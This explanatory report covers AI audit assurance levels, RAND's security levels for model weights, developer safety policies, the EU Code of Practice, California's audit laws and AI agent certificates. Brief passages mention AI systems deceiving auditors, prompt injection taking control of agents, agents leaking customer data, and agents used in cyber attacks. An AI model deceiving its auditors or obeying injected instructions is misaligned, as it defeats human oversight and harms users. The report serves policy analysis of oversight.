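Without a law requiring audits, developers need another reason to accept them. Brundage and colleagues expect much of the pressure to come from business customers, who could rely on one shared audit instead of paying to examine each model themselves. Customers could also use the audit in court as evidence that they took reasonable care. Insurers, some of which have started to exclude harm caused by AI, could offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Governments could require a particular assurance level when they buy AI for health care or defence.

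These incentives are weakest for harm to people who are not customers, such as the victims of an attack carried out with a stolen model. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. They also note that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize selling products. They therefore think governments may eventually have to require audits by law.

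Even with enough demand, there may be too few auditors. An audit team needs experts in AI testing, computer security and company governance, and sometimes in biological weapons. Many of the people who know frontier AI best own shares in the companies that make it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other team members hold shares if they disclosed them. They would also let people who had recently left a developer work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction.

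The small number of frontier developers could also make it hard for auditors to stay independent. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees is considered a threat to its independence. If a firm audited only six frontier developers and charged them all the same, each would provide about 17% of its fees, so all six would exceed either limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work. They also worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits they can't afford. Their remedies include training academic researchers as auditors and giving legal protection to auditors who follow good practice.

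### Five security levels for model weights

An audit of a model's behaviour can miss the risk that someone will steal the model. A thief with the weights can run it without the filters and monitoring the company applies to customers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights and draws on interviews with 32 experts about how to prevent theft. It defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably withstand.

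| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack many targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

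Each level includes the protections of those below it. SL2 mostly means applying good industry practice throughout the company. SL3 adds defences against the company's own staff and gives fewer people access to the model weights. At SL4, the company no longer relies on software alone and builds critical limits into the hardware. At SL5, it must keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, except where customers are using the model.

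The definitions of the security levels specify results, but the accompanying lists of security measures describe methods. A company could follow every item on a list and still be vulnerable, and RAND stresses that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about defending against the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company can't easily settle the question by experiment because it can't arrange a full-scale attack by a foreign government, so any claim to have reached SL5 will rest partly on expert judgement.

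RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but work on it has since become more practical. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written with frontier developers and government partners, set out requirements that companies have to plan for years ahead, such as those for buildings and specialised hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running models at SL5, although its operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software. An essay from the think tank IFP proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

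Protecting a model's weights does not protect the knowledge of how to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar security levels for research ideas. Ideas are in some ways harder to protect than weights, because an engineer can give one away in a short conversation.

### How developers use the security levels

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its capability thresholds in February 2025. In April 2026 it raised the recommendation for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new "Security Level 2+" is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

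Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to accept a lower level than the recommended one if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer followed this rule, they could all stay at SL2 and each point to the others as justification.

Anthropic has moved further away from fixed requirements. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself.

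SL4 is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. At the weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it calls ASL-3 on its own scale. At the research threshold, it plans ambitious security research and detailed logging of its AI development. It makes some further commitments that apply only if competitors do the same.

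Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. This is a problem for any voluntary scheme, but the change also lets Anthropic pass a threshold without reaching the security level it thinks the world needs. GovAI reports a second justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

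Outsiders can't readily tell which of RAND's levels any developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker offers a personal estimate because the companies do not state their levels publicly. Anthropic says it has ASL-3 protections in place, but it defined that level itself. An auditor could confirm a company's level without publishing the details of its defences.

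### Why a single grade would mislead

RAND's levels grade a company's practice, and the AALs grade how well someone has checked that practice. A scheme that combined the two could easily rank companies in the wrong order.

Consider two invented developers, A and B, each with three models. A has stronger practices but chose a lighter audit.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual security | SL3 | SL2 |
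| Safety tests before release | Done for all three models | Skipped for one model |
| Audit | AAL-1, three weeks, one model | AAL-2, six months, all three models |
| Auditor's finding | No serious problem in the model tested | Weak security and one skipped test |

If a newspaper reported only the assurance levels, B would look better because it has a 2 and A has a 1. Adding the security level to the assurance level would give both companies a score of 4. B could then overtake A by paying for an AAL-3 audit, without improving its security.

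Reporting only the findings would correctly rank A ahead, but readers would have little reason to be confident in that ranking. The auditor spent three weeks on one model and might have written the same report if A's security had been terrible.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that half of all developers have a serious hidden problem, and that developers without one always pass. If an AAL-1 audit misses 70% of these problems, the chance that a company with a pass is sound is

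*0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 59%*.

That is only slightly better than the 50% a reader would have assumed without an audit. If an AAL-2 audit misses 30% of the problems, a pass raises the chance to 77%. A failure is different because a serious flaw that an AAL-1 auditor finds and confirms is just as real as one found at AAL-4.

A useful label therefore has to show the finding and the assurance level separately, along with the date and the systems examined. Brundage and colleagues want every audit's public summary to include its scope, level and conclusions. They also expect auditors to let companies fix problems before publication. B might then fix its security and receive a clean report, which would be a good result, but readers would need to know that the fix was recent.

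### The case for tiers and the objections

The strongest practical argument for levels is that companies can start with the lowest one now. Nobody can achieve AAL-4 today, and Brundage and colleagues warn that impossible demands encourage auditors to cut corners. Levels should also make claims easier to compare, because two AAL-1 reports on the same risk ought to rest on similar amounts of evidence. That benefit is still some way off because the field has no agreed and sufficiently detailed criteria for what auditors should test.

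One objection is that companies will stop at the lowest level, much as buildings' scores in graded schemes cluster just above the cut-offs. Brundage and colleagues answer that customers, insurers and governments can ask for higher levels where the stakes are higher, and that a law could tie the required level to a model's capabilities. They also oppose giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit.

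Cost is unlikely to deter developers. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would have added little more than 1% to that cost. Developers may be much less willing to let outsiders read their internal records. A company that wants to avoid this can stop at AAL-1 until an important customer insists on a higher level.

A second objection is that the levels will fall behind the technology. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier relative to the best current systems, so the group of companies that need audits changes as AI improves. They also want standards with lasting goals and methods that auditors can update. But in January 2026 they thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could make very sophisticated plans to undermine an audit, and they did not expect AAL-3, the first level designed to deal with deliberate deception,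 until 2027 at the earliest. Models may therefore be able to fool auditors before audits can detect the deception.

Anthropic no longer recommends fixed safety levels for the industry because the technology is changing so fast. It instead wants each developer to make a strong argument that its systems are safe, preferably to an outside body that can reject the argument. This approach can adapt to new risks more easily than a list of required measures. Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as a good argument, which would make companies harder to compare.

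The third objection is that the highest levels don't work yet. An auditor at AAL-3 or AAL-4 must be confident that the company has left out nothing important, but an employee could carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. For early trials, Brundage and colleagues suggest existing methods, such as placing auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks. Later audits could use zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. Researchers have tested other tools that protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models outside commercial use.

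High assurance can also conflict with high security. Under AAL-3 and AAL-4, several outside teams get deep access to a company's models, while some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors work on the company's premises under supervision, and would show the most sensitive material to only part of the team. These precautions make copying harder, but a foreign intelligence agency would still have more people to bribe or impersonate. A developer that wanted both SL5 and AAL-4 would need auditing tools that check the weights without giving anyone access to them, and no such tool yet works on a frontier model.

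## The EU code of practice and California's verification law

Unlike the pledges and audit levels described so far, schemes in the European Union and California give developers a legal benefit for taking part. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives AI companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A California statute lets a developer cite an audit in its defence in a lawsuit. Both schemes are voluntary, and some companies have declined all or part of the European one.

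### How the Code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it signs the Code. Most must document their models, and all must have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

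Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that does not sign has to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that a company that follows the copyright chapter could still be in breach, because the courts decide what copyright law requires.

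The main advantage of signing is therefore knowing in advance what kind of evidence the regulator will accept. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that companies that haven't signed should expect more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, so even a small percentage reduction could save it millions of euros.

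### What the Safety and Security chapter asks for

The third chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold so that the duties would still cover only the most advanced models.

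Each signatory must write a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories promised to do, but the Code is more specific about the contents and timing. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework must divide each risk into measurable, capability-triggered tiers, including at least one that none of the company's models has reached, and outline the safeguards for each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. This estimate gives the regulator warning of a danger that the company expects, so it is not an adoption target.

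Before releasing a model, the company works through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose.
2. It analyses each one, using tests of the model, scenarios and estimates of how likely and severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for errors such as abilities that the tests failed to draw out.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

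A signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It writes its own criteria for that decision, so two companies could reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the Code requires each signatory to justify its criteria and show them to the regulator.

After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with very few safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith. They must review the framework at least once a year and keep records for ten years. They must also report some serious incidents very quickly, such as within two days for one that affects critical infrastructure.

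### Enforcement dates and the AI Office

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the AI Act that it had already agreed with the member states. The text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists late technical standards among the reasons compliance was harder than expected. That problem mainly concerned "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which the Act treats separately from general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal for the amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

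| Date | What applies to general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

The Commission's AI Office checks compliance with the Code. Signatories must send it their unredacted safety frameworks within five business days of finalising them, and a report on each model before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order companies to recall them. This is stronger checking than any of the American pledges offers, because a regulator with legal powers sees the evidence even if the public does not. Signatories do not receive a certificate, and they have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this would help to reduce risks.

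The Office may not have enough people to read all this closely. In July 2025 the drafters of the safety chapter called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but said that urgent deadlines left nobody to follow developments at the frontier. An understaffed regulator could easily end up confirming that a company has filed its report without checking whether the report is right.

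### Who signed the Code

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral, and many smaller firms with no model near the systemic-risk threshold. Signing the safety chapter required almost nothing of those smaller firms, so the total of 26 is a poor measure of how many developers changed their practices.

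xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

Google signed despite similar worries, warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Of the seven large American developers named here, five signed the whole Code and six signed at least its safety chapter.

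### California's register and its voluntary credential

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which together create two layers of recognition for auditors. The first layer is compulsory for anyone who does a certain kind of audit, and the second is optional.

AB 1405 sets up a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, because California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write such frameworks and comply with them. A purely scientific test of a model's abilities might not count.

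Registration is a much weaker check than accreditation. The auditor describes its services, lists any certificates it holds and explains the standards it uses, but it does not have to pass an examination first. The law relies more on rules of conduct. An auditor may not assess its own work or take on work that involves a conflict of interest. It may not staff an audit with anyone who worked on the same subject for the client in the previous 12 months. Staff may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred the auditor from accepting one for 12 months afterwards.

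The audit report must set out the scope, the results, the remedies for any deficiencies and the matters the auditor could not assess. The auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require either the auditor or the client to publish it. Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor to the state's Government Operations Agency, which can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

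SB 813 adds the optional layer. Auditors can apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs), a status the agency will give to those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider each applicant's technical staff, methods and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the developer, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons that include conflicts of interest and poor cyber security.

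An earlier version of the law, described in an analysis of the California Assembly's *SB 813*, would also have created two tiers of practice, a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The legislature removed both in late August 2026, so the final law grades auditors but not the safety of the companies they audit.

Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom brought some of their dates forward in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026).

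| Step | Date in the statute | Date after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |

The order sets deadlines for the agency, so it does not change the date of the ban. Registration will be optional for auditors for 13 months.

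### What a developer gains from an audit

The statute sets out the legal benefit in one sentence, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It applies to lawsuits over harm from a defendant's development, modification or use of AI. If an audit "has been performed in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

A court can therefore consider the audit, but the developer can still lose. A developer could probably have used an audit as evidence in many negligence cases without this law, so the sentence may add only a little certainty. A law firm writing on Mondaq calls the sentence's exact meaning unclear and suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

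The sentence refers to an audit that took place and does not require the developer to have passed it, so a plaintiff could use the same audit against a developer that ignored its findings. The auditor does not have to be an IVO, as long as it followed an identified standard. Developers may still prefer an IVO because a jury might find one more convincing.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have given developers far more. The March 2025 draft offered civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

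| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence to liability |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proves otherwise |
| September 2026 | The audit is relevant but does not decide the case |

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the May version, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the successive drafts. The early versions would have rewarded certification much more strongly, but private bodies would have issued the certificates, and developers would have had good reason to look for the most lenient one. This was a serious flaw, because a victim could have lost a case over a poor certificate that the victim had no part in choosing. The final version avoids this by letting the court give little weight to a weak audit.

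Some invented numbers show which companies the remaining reward might persuade. Suppose a frontier developer has a 10% chance of facing a lawsuit for $500 million, and an audit costs $1 million. If the audit lowers the chance of losing such a case by *q*, it pays for itself when

*0.1 × q × $500 million > $1 million*,

which means that *q* has to be more than 2 percentage points. That seems achievable. Now suppose a small builder has the same 10% chance of a lawsuit, but for $2 million. Even an audit that guaranteed victory would save it only $200,000 on average, which is less than the cheapest audit in the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for frontier models. A legal reward of this kind will therefore do little for small builders unless somebody offers them much cheaper audits.

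Lawsuits over AI harm are also becoming more likely. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyber attacks by its agents (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Each such case makes evidence of careful practice more valuable. But no developer can yet be sure of the benefit, because the state has not identified any standards under SB 813. The auditors that the Accord's signatories promised to hire by the end of 2026 will have to choose their own standards, which the state may not later accept.

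### Support, opposition and the November recommendations

OpenAI and Anthropic supported California's move towards independent verification. OpenAI is also a member of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that opposed SB 813 until the end. The association argued in its letter to the bill's author that California was creating official auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit or what the audit should examine (Business Software Alliance, 2026).

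The association worried most about fragmentation. Developers sell the same model in many countries, and a joint ISO and IEC committee has already published more than 20 AI standards. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards only "to the extent practicable", so California's criteria could still differ. If several states set their own criteria, a developer might have to pay for several slightly different audits of one model. The law partly addresses this by directing the agency to accept audits done for similar purposes if they meet its requirements.

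The letter is more persuasive on the quality of auditors. SB 813 does not require an IVO to have any minimum experience, hold accreditation or have an outsider validate its methods. The agency could add these conditions in its 2027 criteria, but until then the state's label implies expertise that nobody has defined. The association would prefer developers to assess their own risks, using impact assessments and risk management programmes, but that would remove the outside check.

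By contrast, the report produced in response to Newsom's September order proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). It would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The report drew on advice from four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The order had asked for recommendations by 16 November, including on whether to place IVOs permanently inside developers' offices.

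Under this plan, IVOs would need a licence and would turn the state's standards into detailed tests. They would also send regulators their unredacted findings, according to an Anadolu report carried in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would fill a large gap in AB 1405, under which only the developer automatically receives the audit report.

The report also suggests that state officials could assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Banning payment that depends on an audit's result does not remove this pressure, because a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

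None of these proposals is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Illinois has gone further than California by passing a bill that requires annual independent audits of frontier models, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) calls the first such state requirement.

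There is also a case for waiting. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) warns that governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It supports letting companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims, and recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI. A mandatory audit law passed before there are enough good auditors could produce many shallow audits.

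### Whether the legal reward explains who joined

California's scheme is too new to test this, but the EU's offers some evidence. All seven large American developers faced the same Act and could have had the same advantage. Their decisions about the Code can also be compared with those about the Accord, which has no legal reward.

| Company | EU Code, with a legal advantage | Accord, without one |
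|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Signed in full | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed in full | Did not sign |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | Signed |
| Meta | Declined | Signed |

Of the two schemes, Microsoft and Amazon joined only the one that offered a reward, which fits the theory that the reward matters. Google's decision to sign a Code it had criticised fits too, because a company with doubts about the contents needs some other reason to join. The absence of Chinese developers is also consistent with the theory, if they expected to gain less from an easier relationship with European regulators.

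Meta did the reverse. Despite its enormous business in Europe, it turned down the Code's legal advantage and signed the Accord, which offered none. The most likely explanation is that Meta didn't think an advantage in dealing with the regulator was worth the burden of complying. The Code contained detailed commitments that the regulator would check, while the Accord was a single page of loosely worded promises that Meta's chief executive reportedly helped to write.

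xAI provides a closer comparison because it made different choices about parts of the same Code. Each chapter offers a similar advantage, namely an accepted way to comply with the duties it covers. If the advantage alone had decided the matter, xAI should have signed all three. It signed the chapter closest to what it had already promised at Seoul and rejected the one that might have restricted its use of copyrighted material. The Code may also have hurried along xAI's overdue safety framework, which appeared in the month the EU duties began.

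The most plausible interpretation is that a legal reward leads companies to join a scheme if they already do most of what it requires, but not if compliance would be expensive. A sample of seven companies is too small to establish this firmly, especially since the Code and the Accord differ in many ways besides their legal effects. The signatories may also have joined to win the goodwill of European governments and customers.

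### Whether such a scheme is still voluntary

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and it may face more questions from the regulator. The Code is therefore much closer to an optional way of obeying a law than to a voluntary scheme that firms can ignore. Its high uptake among American developers is weak evidence that they would have accepted similar commitments without the Act.

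SB 813 is more clearly voluntary on paper, since it says no developer has to engage an IVO or have an audit to operate in California. The Business Software Alliance objects that companies will buy audits anyway, to protect themselves in court. It asked the legislature to state that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence or fault. The final law says only that failing to comply with a standard does not create liability on its own.

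A plaintiff could therefore argue, alongside other evidence of carelessness, that a careful developer would have had an audit. The argument would be weak if few developers had one and much stronger if nearly all of them did. As more developers got audits, pressure on the rest could grow without any change in the law, though they could still decline and defend their other precautions.

The prospect of a mandatory rule gives developers another reason to join early. A developer that expects California to require audits in a year or two can benefit from starting now to learn what they involve. It could perhaps also influence the standards, since SB 813 gives engineers from competing AI companies a place in the state's working groups. That reason would disappear if Congress overrode the states. A draft House bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, although it also proposes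 its own third-party audits.

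## Certificates for AI agents and AI management systems

The EU Code and SB 813 matter most to companies that train models. The many firms that build products on those models can choose from two main certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, while AIUC-1 covers how a particular AI agent behaves. Both are voluntary and involve an outside auditor.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

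ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. ISO 14001 does the same for environmental management. CEPA, a think tank, summarises a company's main duties as assigning responsibility for AI, assessing risks, documenting decisions, monitoring performance and responding when problems emerge.

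An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The full text contains many more duties, and *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing against the standard, needed 159 questions to cover all those that an auditor could assess separately. The duties apply to companies that train models, use AI or sell products containing it, so a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model can hold the certificate.

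Private certification bodies, not ISO itself, carry out the audits, and a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies. An auditor normally reads the company's documents first, then interviews staff and examines records to see whether the company does what it wrote down. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

A certificate covers only the activities within its stated scope. The one that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A customer using a different AWS AI service could not assume that the auditor had looked at that service. AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings a year after the announcement.

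The standard also does not cover how any given model behaves. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* states that it "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches". A company that knows its agent sometimes reveals customers' data could keep its certificate if it assesses that risk, writes a plan to reduce it and follows the plan, even if the agent still leaks data occasionally. The auditor should object only if the company ignores the leaks or departs from its own procedures. The advantage of certifying a process is that the certificate, unlike a set of test results, can remain valid after a change of model.

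In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a standard, separate from ISO/IEC 42001, on quality controls for providers of high-risk AI. Once the Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will have done much of the same work but will not get this presumption.

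### Who holds ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Nobody appears to have published a count of certificates by firm size. The closest figure comes from BSI, the British standards body and a large certifier, which reports that more than 100 organisations are working with it to gain the certificate. That figure includes companies that have not finished and excludes other certifiers' customers. Even if all 100 were small builders and already certified, they would make up only 0.1% of a market of 100,000.

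AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known holders of the certificate, and all are very large. Some younger software companies also have it, including Miro, an online whiteboard company. Firms with very few staff have less reason to get it. ISMS.online, which sells compliance management software, concedes that a formal management system may be premature for a team of five with a prototype and no revenue. This is fairly persuasive because the company would profit from the opposite advice.

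### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Its requirements fall into six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. They address risks that older certificates barely cover, such as prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page take control of an agent that reads it.

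Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a compliance product, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls under them. AIUC issues only one grade of certificate, so the optional controls do not form a higher tier. A buyer has to read the audit report to learn whether a company did more than the minimum.

*AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the certified vendor Fin, divides the process into four steps. The auditors' announcements describe who does what.

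1. The company chooses the product to certify, names the staff responsible and sets up an environment for testing. AIUC makes a first assessment of what is missing.
2. The auditor collects evidence about the company's policies, legal documents and technical controls. This includes reviewing the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The company fixes the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios based on real incidents. It looks for invented answers, unsafe use of tools and weakness against deliberate manipulation. The company fixes what AIUC finds.
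4. The auditor completes the report and AIUC issues a certificate, which is valid for 12 months.

AIUC repeats the technical tests at least once a quarter, and the auditor reviews the company's controls once a year. Quarterly testing is an advantage over ISO/IEC 42001, because a builder can change an agent's instructions or tools in an afternoon and the model's supplier can replace the underlying model. Even quarterly results can be out of date, though, since Brundage and colleagues warned that findings about frontier systems can become misleading within weeks. The security specialist Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

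Few firms can do the audits. Schellman (2026) became the first in February 2026. Its chief executive criticised the White House Accord for not defining a qualified auditor. BSI also audits the operational controls. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) gained full accreditation in November, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. Sensiba described itself as one of only a few accredited firms.

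After certifying an agent, a company can choose to buy insurance from AIUC against losses the agent causes. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* recommends treating the standard and the insurance as related but separate offerings.

In October 2026 AIUC also partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The partners describe the result as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that it combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's general controls that many business customers already ask for. A small builder that has to produce a SOC 2 report anyway could therefore add the agent tests with less extra work.

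### What the certificate can miss

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. A vendor could certify a simple agent that answers questions and then sell customers another that also issues refunds, so the part that fails may be one that nobody examined. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

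He also warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains, where compliance is a matter of judgement. A company might meet such a requirement with a well-written policy on harmful outputs, even if nobody has tested whether the agent follows it.

The number of tests is a poor guide to how strict they were. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, announced that three of its products had gone through more than 2,000 technical evaluations. It did not report how many the products failed at first. Testing fifty attacks that work in different ways could also reveal more than testing a thousand rewordings of the same attack.

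### The companies that have certified agents

At least four companies had obtained AIUC-1 certificates by early December 2026, according to company announcements and guides: UiPath, Fin, the audit software company Fieldguide and the finance software company BlackLine. The number is higher if other holders did not publicise their certificates. Press releases are also a bad substitute for a register, because companies rarely announce that a certificate has lapsed.

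These four are specialised software companies that sell to other businesses, and UiPath is listed in New York. None is one of the tiny firms that make up most of the market. Three claimed to be the first in their category to be certified: UiPath as an "enterprise automation platform", Fieldguide (2026) as an AI platform for audit and advisory work, and BlackLine as an "agentic financial operations platform", as Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. A vendor can set itself apart this way only while its competitors have no certificate. Later applicants will need another reason to get certified, most likely a customer who requires it.

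Some of the early holders also have ties to the scheme. UiPath helped write the standard as a founding technical contributor, and Fieldguide's software supports AIUC-1 audits. Their decision to join is therefore weak evidence of demand from the wider market. These ties don't make their certificates worthless, since companies that understand a standard well are likely to meet it early.

### The STAR registry

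A company that is not ready for an audit can start with the STAR registry, a public list of cloud and AI providers run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group. The registry's levels are tiers of assurance. At Level 1, a provider publishes its own answers to a standard questionnaire about its security controls. At Level 2, an outside auditor assesses the provider. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

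Level 1 is useful even without an audit, because anyone can compare a provider's public answers with what it does. A false answer is also riskier for the provider in public than in a private sales document. But a questionnaire depends on the provider knowing its own weaknesses, and a small provider may honestly report that a control works when it does not.

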